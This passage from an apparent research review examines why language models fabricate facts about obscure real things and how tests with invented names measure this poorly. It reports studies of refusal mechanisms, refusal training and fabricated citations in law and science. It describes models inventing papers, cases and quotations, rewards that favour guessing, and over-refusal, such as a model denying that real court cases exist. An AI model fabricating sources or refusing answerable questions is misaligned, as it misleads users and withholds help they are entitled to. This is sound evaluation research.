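Lindsey and colleagues then activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, and Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

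### A familiar name and an unknown paper

The most important case for invented-name tests is a question about a real researcher. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

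| Person | Real? | Name recognised? | Haiku's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Yes | Yes | Gives the right sport |
| Michael Batkin | No | No | Declines |
| Josh Batson | Yes | No | Declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Yes, weakly | Names a paper he did not write |

Haiku declined the questions about Batkin and Batson through very similar pathways, although only Batson is a real person. Karpathy's name activated some of the same known-entity and known-answer features as Jordan's, though more weakly. Haiku refused once Lindsey and colleagues had suppressed these features substantially. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to switch off the refusal, even though Haiku could not name one of his papers.

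A model can recognise a name without having learned a particular fact about it, and a refusal mechanism that depends on the name will fail in that case. A test with an invented name can't detect this failure if the name is unfamiliar to the model.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model declines 95% of questions about names it doesn't recognise, whether the names are invented or real, and gets the other 5% wrong. It answers 90% of questions about names it does recognise, and 60% of those answers are wrong. If *r* is the share of names it recognises in a set of questions about obscure real entities, then:

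*share of wrong answers* = 0.05 × (1 − *r*) + 0.9 × 0.6 × *r*

| Share of names recognised | False acceptance rate | Obscure real questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 15% |
| 50% | 5% | 30% |
| 80% | 5% | 44% |

The false acceptance rate predicts the fabrication rate only when the model recognises none of the names. If the model recognised half the names, teaching it to reject every unfamiliar one would reduce its wrong answers only from about 30% to 27%. The same mechanism could produce the gap between invented and little-known works that Fan and colleagues found in HalluHard.

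We don't know how often models behave as Haiku did with Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating at least once. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they reported were successes. The Karpathy case makes one cause of fabrication credible, but it doesn't show how much fabrication that cause explains.

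### Recognition without refusal

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested the mechanism on more names and newer models. Gemma-4-12B refused 24% of questions about 42 well-known Polish athletes, 81% about 42 obscure real ones and 64% about 42 invented ones. It was therefore at least as likely to refuse questions about obscure real athletes as about invented ones, although with so few athletes, the gap between 81% and 64% could be due to chance.

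Brzezinka then found the direction in the model's internal state that best separated familiar from unfamiliar athletes. Pushing the state towards "familiar" cut refusals to zero for both the obscure and the invented athletes, and the model fluently invented biographies. Pushing it far enough the other way made the model refuse every question about the well-known athletes. Random changes of the same size only produced garbled text.

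This supports the idea that one signal controls refusals for both invented and unknown real names, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Brzezinka combined obscure and invented athletes when calculating the direction, which made it likely to affect both. The signal also did not show which unfamiliar athletes the model would refuse to answer questions about. Activity in later layers did, so something besides familiarity must influence the final decision.

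The largest model from each of three other families (Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B) gave 1,600 answers about real and invented Polish people and places without refusing once. Yet when Brzezinka trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state and gave it one real name and one invented name, it picked out the invented one 86% to 93% of the time. A classifier that saw only the letters in the names scored 79%, so spelling explains only part of this result.

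A model with a high false acceptance rate may therefore still have the information needed to recognise invented names, but that information doesn't make it refuse. Bielik-11B answered every question, even though its familiarity score rose with an entity's popularity. The share of correct answers rose too, from 6% for the least popular tenth of the real entities to 68% for the most popular tenth.

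On the same set of names, Gemma-4 refused 62% of questions about invented entities and 44% of those about real ones. About 90% of its answers about real entities were wrong, so it gave wrong answers to roughly half of all the questions about them (0.56 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50). The other three models gave wrong answers to between 84% and 98%. A test with invented names would have correctly ranked Gemma-4 first by this measure, but because it refused more often, not because its answers were reliable. The test would have given the other three models identical scores.

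Gemma-4's refusal rate also varied with the subject. The model refused between 52% and 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies. A low false acceptance rate on invented people may therefore be a poor predictor of how the model answers questions about obscure places.

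In an earlier study of the Bielik models, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka found a similar gap between recognizing a name and knowing about it. The models' internal signals separated well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but were much worse at predicting whether an answer would be correct.

### Unanswerable questions and wrong answers

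If recognising a name and knowing a fact are separate, a signal that identifies unanswerable questions might miss wrong answers to answerable ones. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner sorted each model's questions into answerable ones it got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones.

Wagner trained classifiers on the models' internal states to recognise unanswerable questions. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the classifiers picked out the unanswerable one at least 97% of the time. But they placed the questions a model got wrong close to the ones it got right. This was still true when Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of the training data, so training on those questions does not explain it.

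By contrast, the models' confidence, measured by the probabilities they gave to their own words, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in most models but barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. Wagner concludes that developers treat two different failures as one when they use a single confidence threshold to decide when a model should abstain.

A model could become very good at detecting unanswerable questions, such as those about an invented person, without making fewer mistakes on questions that have answers, such as those about Karpathy's papers.

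The 97% figure overstates how well the models detect unanswerable questions, because a classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 87%. Invented names were also an unusually easy case. Gemma 2 2B's confidence distinguished questions about invented countries from questions about real ones 90% of the time. Wagner also tested real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption. On the Reddit questions, confidence was close to chance in all five models, at 49% to 58%. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better, at about 70% to 78%, but far worse than on the artificial questions.

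Telling a model to look for false assumptions mostly made it challenge questions more often, whether or not they were sound. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of the Reddit questions that contained a false assumption, up from none, but it also challenged 57% of the sound ones. The model was more selective when Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the internal classifier flagged, challenging 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions.

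Models contain some information about whether a particular answer will be right. Wagner's classifiers for correctness ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 60% of the time in the two smallest models and 80% to 88% in the three larger ones. Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature in an earlier Gemma model that did so 73% of the time. This feature responds to text about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Such a signal could help predict whether an individual answer is true, but invented names can't be used to test it.

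### A correction that comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, give a different account of how models decide whether to answer. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and identified the components, about 5% of each model's total, that most affected whether a reply would begin with an answer or an abstention. Components that favoured answering generally acted in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining generally acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

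Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to refuse by default unless recognizing a name suppresses the refusal, whereas in the models Nguyen and colleagues studied, the tendency to answer builds up first and abstention is a late correction. The accounts may differ because developers train refusals in different ways. Three model families also never refused Brzezinka's questions, which would be hard to explain if they had a strong default refusal.

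Nguyen and colleagues also used different kinds of questions. Some had no definite answer and others were about texts that didn't contain the answer, so unfamiliar names played little part. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results don't show what happens when a model recognises Karpathy's name but not his papers.

Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues show how a developer could improve a probe score by making a model more cautious in general. The unmodified models leaned towards answering 30% of the unanswerable questions and towards declining 32% of the answerable ones. Moderately strengthening the components that favour abstaining cut the first figure to 20% but raised the second to 42%. Even when they multiplied the signal from these components by 1,000, the models still answered some of the unanswerable questions.

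The models' internal activity also contained information about when to answer that the models did not fully use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether to answer based on the activity of these components. It wrongly declined only 13% of the answerable questions and made the right choice about 12 percentage points more often overall than the models did. As in Brzezinka's study, the models often answered despite internal signs that they should abstain.

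### Larger models and further training

Most of the models in these studies have 2 to 14 billion parameters, while the leading commercial models are much larger. There is some evidence that the findings hold for larger models. Nguyen and colleagues obtained a similar improvement with models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial model, though a lightweight one from 2024.

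But larger models may behave differently. Wagner's correctness classifiers worked much better on them, which suggests that they carry more information about whether they can recall a specific fact. If a model used that information, it could decline the question about Karpathy's papers while still recognising his name. Many newer models also reason at length before they reply, which may help them detect that they can't recall a fact. These studies examined the model's state before or at the start of an answer, so they don't show how much this reasoning helps.

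The line between familiar and unfamiliar names can also move during training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on artificial documents, a method safety researchers use to give a model new beliefs or habits. They then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including made-up names unrelated to the documents, such as the supposed drug "tavoxidine".

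Before this training, Qwen3-14B's probability of rating something as real was, on average, 87 percentage points higher for real things than for made-up ones. Afterwards the gap was 31 points. In Llama 3.3 70B, it shrank from 78 points to 23. Adding the same kind of training at an earlier stage reduced the gaps much less, to 70 and 66 points.

Nutter and colleagues measured whether models believed in made-up things, but did not test whether they fabricated more about obscure real ones. Still, a model that has come to believe in tavoxidine would probably also accept more invented names, even if the training did not change its knowledge of real drugs.

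## Refusal training: whether it carries over from artificial questions to real ones

A model trained to decline one kind of question often declines other kinds too. But researchers have mostly tested this on questions that have no answer, where declining is always right. Their results don't show whether a model trained on artificial questions would give users fewer false answers about obscure real things. A developer needs to know this before using probe scores to judge a training change.

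### Training on the model's own mistakes

One way to teach refusal is to find real questions that a model gets wrong and train it to express doubt about them. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this with three LLaMA-type models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. They had each model answer every training question, then added "I am sure" to the training example if the answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The trained model gives an answer and then states whether it is sure, and "unsure" counts as a refusal.

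Sorting the questions this way requires an answer key. In a second version, Zhang and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers disagreed:

*u* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of the ten replies that gave a particular answer. If all ten agree, *u* is 0. If two answers come up five times each, *u* is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest *u* got the "unsure" label. This method could suit obscure subjects with no reference source, although a model that gives the same false answer ten times would count as sure.

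To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues trained the models on half of the subjects in a dataset and tested them on the other half. They used average precision, which is 100% if a model is more confident in all its right answers than in any wrong one. The first version of R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary training on the same questions in four of six comparisons. The gains were large only for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 77% rather than 64% on factual questions and 77% rather than 67% on exam questions. For the smaller models, the differences ranged from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.3. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so even the large gains may not come entirely from better knowledge of its limits.

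Zhang and colleagues also asked the models about made-up concepts. The R-Tuning models refused 96% to 99% of these questions, while models with ordinary training refused 1% to 21%. The training data came from ordinary question-answering and fact-checking sets, so refusal learned on real questions carried over to invented ones. If developers train on invented names, users need refusal to carry over from invented questions to real ones.

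However, the comparison includes no answerable questions, so general caution could explain the 96% to 99%. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes a better check, which measures whether the trained model still answers the test questions the original model got right and declines those it got wrong.

### Adding unanswerable maths problems

The other way to teach refusal is to train a model on artificial questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tried this with four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems, a common way to improve a model's reasoning. One version of the training used only solvable problems, and another replaced 10% of them with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by removing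 necessary information or making it vague.

One of these problems no longer states which number a sequence starts from. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that the sequence had 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model trained with some unanswerable problems replied that it didn't know.

Every training question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But when all the training problems were solvable, that reply never earned a reward, and refusals fell in all four models. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after each version of the training.

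| Model | Maths: solvable only | Maths: 10% unanswerable | Factual: solvable only | Factual: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat version | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The maths questions in the table come from a different dataset, labelled by hand, so three of the models must have learned more than o3-mini's writing style. Refusal also carried over to factual questions, although the training contained only maths.

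However, these factual questions are ones nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, rather than questions about obscure things. Shi and colleagues did not test any answerable factual questions, so false refusals could explain part of the improvement. All three Qwen models declined factual questions more often than the maths questions they had trained for. The factual questions may be easier to recognise as unanswerable, but the models may also have learned to decline anything that isn't a complete maths problem.

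The models did stay selective within maths. Their accuracy on solvable problems fell by 5 percentage points or less on four tests, and by up to 10 points on a fifth test with only 40 questions. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. With half unanswerable, Qwen 2.5 7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

### Why the reward still favours guessing about real things

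Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learn to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but the reward they used doesn't require this. A model gets 1 point for solving a solvable problem or declining an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise. It therefore gets nothing for declining a solvable problem, even if it can't solve it.

Suppose a developer used the same reward for factual questions. Let *q* be the model's estimate of the probability that a question has no answer, and *p* the chance that its guess is right if there is one. The expected rewards are:

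- **Guessing:** (1 − *q*) × *p*
- **Declining:** *q*

| Question about | *q* | *p* | Reward for guessing | Reward for declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wholly unfamiliar invented name | 90% | 5% | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| A little-known real painter | 5% | 10% | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| An obscure fact about a famous person | 0% | 1% | 0.01 | 0 |

The best policy is to decline the question about the invented name and guess on the other two, even though the guess about the painter would be wrong roughly nine times out of ten. Such training could bring the false acceptance rate close to zero and still encourage fabrication about real things. R-Tuning avoids this because it labels a question "unsure" whenever the model gets it wrong, whether or not an answer exists.

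Models don't follow such incentives exactly, so a model that has learned to admit ignorance about aliens might also admit it about a painter. But Wagner found that internal signals for unanswerable questions barely respond to a model's wrong answers, which is a reason to doubt that this would happen reliably.

### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

The most direct test would be to train a model to reject invented names and then count its false answers about obscure real people, works and places. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this, although one may have been overlooked.

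In the closest study, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) changed a model's internal state instead of training it. They wrote 64 pairs of questions that differ only in whether the name is real, such as who wrote "Pride and Prejudice" and who wrote the invented novel "Starlight Reverie". They then averaged the difference between Qwen3-4B's internal states on the two kinds of question to get a direction associated with abstaining.

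They then added this direction while the model answered 128 new pairs. At some layers, this made the model abstain more often on both the invented names and the real ones. Directions that Itai and colleagues calculated from ambiguous questions and from harmful requests also affected abstention on invented names. The three kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a component, so a developer who strengthens refusal with invented names may partly be strengthening general caution.

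The real names came from Natural Questions, a collection of ordinary web searches, rather than from a set of obscure names. The experiment shows that a change based on invented names can affect answers about real ones, but it doesn't show whether the change prevents false answers or mostly suppresses correct ones.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Training for other purposes can also change how often a model refuses. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked a necessary detail, some rested on a false assumption, and others had no known answer. The paper also compared two models trained to reason at length with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on maths and science, the subjects this training usually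 covers.

They also tested Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the first two stages, when the models learned from example answers and human preferences. It fell in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result.

Kirichenko and colleagues also gave a reasoning model called s1.1 a larger reasoning budget. It solved more problems but abstained no more often, and on one dataset it abstained less often. Its reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

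Later results are more mixed. In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model, at low and medium effort. The table shows its false acceptance rates.

| Question | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of an invented entity | 61.5% | 57.7% |
| Date of an invented entity | 56.2% | 38.0% |
| Place of an invented entity | 80.4% | 67.5% |
| Whether an invented entity exists | 4.7% | 3.9% |

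These rates are high, given that five of the six small models in the main PhantomBench test accepted fewer than half of the same questions about meaning. But Jung and Gonen had no version of GPT-OSS without reasoning training, so the cause could be something about the model other than that training. More reasoning effort lowered every rate in the table, though only slightly for meanings. The rates exclude replies that never reached a final answer. At medium effort, GPT-OSS often ran out of space while still reasoning, so its rate might have been different if it had finished those replies.

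Fan and colleagues found that the effect of thinking on abstention depends on the model. In their short questions about art, research and other subjects, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking on, especially about niche things, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. The difference was similar in HalluHard's long answers, where thinking lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, but DeepSeek's was 75.8% without thinking and 76.8% with it.

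These studies may disagree partly because they change different things. Kirichenko and colleagues mainly compared models before and after reasoning training, whereas Fan and colleagues switched thinking on and off in models that already had such training. What developers reward probably matters too, since o4-mini and GPT-5-mini both reason before they answer but abstained at very different rates on SimpleQA.

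GPT-5.2 is the only case here where a change in abstention clearly extends to obscure real things. Fan and colleagues suggest that effective thinking makes a model more aware of what it doesn't know. It might, for example, try to recall a paper's DOI and notice that it can't. A test with only invented works would have underestimated this change, because abstention rose most on niche knowledge. But some of the extra abstentions may have been false refusals, since questions about niche works have answers.

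### Invented microbes and names that look wrong

A model can also reject an invented name because it looks wrong. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), a team led by the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, asked 57 models about 200 invented microbes. The team made 50 names of each of four types, which varied in realism.

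| Type of name | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field |
| Two Latin-style words | *Solispira lumina* |
| Real genus with an invented species | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
| Invented genus with a real species word | *Temporibacter coli* |

The models only had to rate their knowledge of each microbe as limited, moderate or extensive, or reply "NA" if the species was not real or they had no information. Any rating except "NA" counted as a hallucination. By this measure, the models hallucinated on 33.6% of the names overall, ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B.

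This is a strict standard for a reply of "limited", especially when the genus is real and the model may know something about it. According to the test's website, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, the weakest models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge for about 65% of the names, while the leading models did so for at most 0.5%.

Münch and colleagues designed the four types as a scale of realism, but they draw no conclusion in their discussion about whether acceptance rose with realism. They report the rates for each type only in a chart of individual models. Acceptance could have differed greatly between types, even though the overall rate was 33.6%. For instance, the overall rate would be the same if the models had rejected every pair of English words and accepted about 45% of the other names.

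The difference matters because even obscure real bacteria have Latin-style names. *Qipengyuania sphaerica* had only five Google results when Münch and colleagues searched for it, but its name follows the usual form. A model could pass a quarter of the test just by rejecting names like "Amber Field" that don't look like bacteria, but this habit would never lead it to decline a question about a real species. Results for the realistic names are therefore more relevant to users than the average.

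GPT-5-nano, which did best on the invented microbes, also replied "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models, so some of its success may come from general caution. But on the long answers in HalluHard, it had the highest hallucination rate of the 17 model versions that Fan and colleagues tested, at 85%. Choosing one of four ratings is much easier than writing a long answer with references, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, they show that a nearly perfect probe score can reveal little about a small model's answers on difficult real subjects.

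The models' ratings of their knowledge of real species were somewhat more useful for judging individual answers. When Münch and colleagues asked for traits such as cell shape, accuracy averaged 72.6% where a model rated its knowledge of the species as limited and 79.7% where it rated its knowledge as extensive.

### Three reasons a good score might not transfer

A model might reject invented names but still fabricate about obscure real things because it has memorised the test, has learned what invented names look like, or can detect only names that are completely unfamiliar to it.

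Models can memorise test questions when those questions, or very similar ones, are in their training data. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that Tülu's training data include part of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that models should decline, and that AbstentionBench uses other questions from it. Testing with newly generated names would reveal whether a model had only memorised old ones.

Learned cues are harder to detect, because new names from the same program may have the same style. The wording of the questions can also reveal that the model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models notice that a supplied text lacks the answer, creates some of its questions by replacing a price with "an undisclosed amount". A model trained on many such examples could learn to refuse whenever it sees that phrase. Itai and colleagues' matched pairs remove differences in wording, but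 the names can still look invented.

The third explanation is that the model has a real skill that works only in a narrow range of cases. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal seems to stop answers only about names the model doesn't recognise.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Question about | Memorised items | Learned cues | Skill limited to unknown names |
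|---|---|---|---|
| New invented names in the same style | Fabricates | Declines | Declines |
| New invented names in a different style | Fabricates | Fabricates | Declines |
| Well-known real things whose names look invented | Answers | Declines | Answers |
| Real things with ordinary names that are absent from the training data | Fabricates | Fabricates | Declines |
| Real things that appear a few times in the training data | Fabricates | Fabricates | Fabricates |

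All three predict fabrication in the last row, so the gap that Fan and colleagues found between invented and niche works cannot establish which is right, but tests of the other rows can. Researchers could use species described after a model's training ended, or names from a model with public training data, such as OLMo, because they could count how often each name appears in that data.

The R-Tuning results on made-up concepts are some evidence against the first two explanations, at least for those models. Their training was not built around invented names, so they had little chance to memorise such names or learn their style. General caution could still explain the results, and it would make a model decline more questions in every row, including those about well-known things.

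New test items prevent memorisation, and more varied names make cues less useful, but neither would help a model that declines only when a name is wholly unknown. That model needs training on real questions about things it partly knows, with a reward for declining those it would get wrong. To check whether this works better, a developer could train one copy of a model on invented names and another on its own mistakes about obscure real things, then count each copy's right and wrong answers to new questions about obscure real things.

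## Citations, court cases and software packages that the model invents itself

A fictitious-entity probe contains the false name, so the model only has to detect it. In much of the fabrication that has caused trouble in practice, the model supplies the false name itself. A lawyer asks for precedents, a student for sources or a programmer for code, and the model produces a case, paper or package that doesn't exist. Some models that are good at detecting false names still often produce them.

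### Noticing a false name and not writing one

Suppose a user asks for ten papers on a topic and the model can name only four real ones. The request contains no unfamiliar name that could prompt a refusal. The model writes each title a word or part of a word at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, so there is no complete title to recognise until the model has already written it. To avoid fabricating, the model has to stop after the fourth paper and tell the user that it can't name any more.

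Recognizing an invented title is therefore a different ability from refraining from inventing one. A model with a false acceptance rate of zero could still write six invented titles. Llama 2 7B came close to this in HALoGEN. It denied that any of the impossible meetings had happened, but most of the papers it listed could not be found.

Models rarely cite references unless asked. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models, and also gave the models prompts that did not ask for sources. None of the 3,030 replies to those prompts contained a formal citation. The paper concludes that the request to cite, rather than a deep tendency in the models, induces the fabrication. But a model that cites nothing can still state false facts, which leaves the reader with no reference to check. Programmers can't avoid invented packages by leaving out a request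 for them, because code has to name the packages it uses.

### Real papers with invented content

The main part of HalluHard puts models under this kind of pressure with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and each question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. Fan and colleagues based the research questions on real papers published by 2023, half of them with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. One of these questions is how survival analysis deals with censored observations.

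Fan and colleagues score the research answers by having a language model extract claims, each pairing a statement with its cited source, and sampling up to five per answer. A judge model then searches the web, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the statement. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The table shows the results for models answering without web search.

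| Share of research claims | GPT-5.2 with thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference failed | 28.1% | 38.6% |
| Content not supported | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Reference sound, but content not supported | about 46% | about 45% |

The last row is the difference between the first two. The subtraction works because a claim that fails on its reference also fails on content, at least under the version of the judge's instructions printed for legal cases. Opus got more references wrong than GPT-5.2, but the two models attached unsupported content to real sources about equally often. Among claims with a sound reference, the content failed in nearly two-thirds of GPT-5.2's and nearly three-quarters of Opus's.

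No probe can detect this failure, because the paper exists and the model correctly treats it as real. Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's details often appear only in its full text, so a model can learn which paper to cite without learning what the paper found.

The judge is strict, so these failure rates can include true claims. A reference fails if any detail is wrong. The judge rejected one real article because the model gave its last page as 644 instead of 645. The 28.1% and 38.6% are therefore upper limits on the share of invented papers, if the judge made no other mistakes. Content fails if the source supports only part of the statement, even if the rest is true. On a sample of research claims, the judge agreed with human readers on 97% of references and 88% of content decisions. Errors on that scale could not explain failure rates of 74% and 84%.

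The scoring also ignores hedges and admissions of ignorance, so it measures how often a model is wrong when it makes a claim. In HalluLens, tests with invented names predicted errors among answered questions less well than errors among all questions, and there is even less reason to expect them to predict the content failures in HalluHard.

### Real cases and false premises

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four now-obsolete models on both kinds of task in American law, using 5,000 real cases from each of three levels of the federal courts. Some questions required the model to supply a name or number, such as the official citation of a case or a precedent that its opinion cites. Across all the questions with checkable answers, the models hallucinated between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time.

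Other questions contained a false premise. They asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, or for the year a court overruled a case that still stands. As in fictitious-entity probes, the user supplies the falsehood and the model should reject it, but here the cases and judges are real. The table gives the error rates for Supreme Court cases when the prompt included no worked examples.

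| Model | False dissent accepted | False overruling accepted | Wrong citation for a real case | Wrong precedent named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 53% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 82% | 68% | 94% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 3% | 94% | 99% |

Of the four models, Llama 2 was by far the best at rejecting false premises and the worst at supplying citations and precedents, so anyone who chose a legal assistant by the first two columns would have picked the least reliable one.

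Llama 2 did so well partly because it denied that real things existed. Asked about a dissent that a justice never wrote, it often replied that the case or the justice did not exist. Dahl and colleagues still counted these replies as successful rejections of a false premise, as most tests with invented names would. When the prompt included three worked examples, Llama 2 wrongly denied the existence of practically every real case in the sample.

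The results are more encouraging for probes without Llama 2, because ranking the other three models by false overrulings gives the same order as ranking them on either real task. Ranking them by false dissents does not, because GPT-3.5 accepted half as many as GPT-4. Llama 2 denies everything, and in a group this small, one such model is enough to disrupt the ranking. When it is included, Kendall's tau with wrong precedents is 0 for false overrulings and -0.33 for false dissents.

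A wrong precedent in this study may also be a real case that the opinion doesn't cite. Someone preparing a brief could find a real but irrelevant case harder to spot than an invented one.

Dahl and colleagues' results for quotations show how easily models can stop declining to answer. They asked for any quotation from a given court opinion. For cases from the federal appeals courts, GPT-3.5's rate of false quotations was essentially zero when the prompt contained only the question and 100% when it also contained three examples. GPT-4's rate rose from 0.1% to 64%. The models' knowledge of the cases was the same in both conditions, and the study counts abstentions as correct, so the most likely explanation is that the models declined until the examples showed them what an answer should look like.

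The false-premise results were also no guide to the reliability of individual answers. Dahl and colleagues estimated each model's confidence by asking it the same question ten more times and counting how often it gave the same answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, which accepted nearly every false premise, and 42 points for Llama 2, which accepted almost none. Repeating a question would therefore have exposed more of PaLM 2's errors than Llama 2's.

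### What reaches the courts

In the best-known case of legal fabrication, *Mata v. Avianca*, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a database of such incidents. It contained about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

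The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, but some of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. The four quarters add up to 1,390, while the database has grown by about 1,620 since December, so he has probably been adding older cases as well.

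The number of court decisions listed in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a poor measure of how often models fabricate. The list generally includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An invented case is therefore usually counted only if the person filing it misses the error and an opponent or judge notices it. Even if models stayed the same, the count would change if lawyers became more careful or judges more suspicious. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They may be less likely than lawyers to spot a bad citation.

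Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the database covers false quotations from real cases and misrepresentations of them, as well as invented precedents. These are the legal equivalent of HalluHard's content failures, and they can remain after a brief is corrected. The commentary *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations. The other side's lawyer admitted using an AI tool and filed a new version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Looking up the case names would not have revealed the problem in either version.

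### References in published papers

Early chatbots invented a large share of the references they gave. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. References to nonexistent works rose sharply after researchers began using language models widely, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. They are spread thinly across many papers, and are more common in fields that adopted AI quickly and among small teams and early-career researchers. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

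This total, like the court count, depends on what people fail to check as well as on what models write. It also leaves out real papers cited for claims they don't support. In HalluHard, both models in the table made that error more often than they gave a failed reference. If the same were true of published papers, the audit would have missed most of the faulty citations. The error may be less common there, though, because authors presumably know the papers they cite better than a model without web search does.

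Yin also found that the invented references disproportionately credit prominent scholars. A made-up title may therefore come with a familiar author's name, which would not prompt the model to refuse.

Some signals help identify individual false references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. Models seldom invent the same title independently, but a real paper can be in all of their training data. A classifier using only the citation's text could also pick out the fabricated one from a pair about 88% of the time, mainly because fabricated citations list fewer authors. Both methods check the reference itself, which a model's overall score on invented names cannot do.

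### Code that uses something nonexistent

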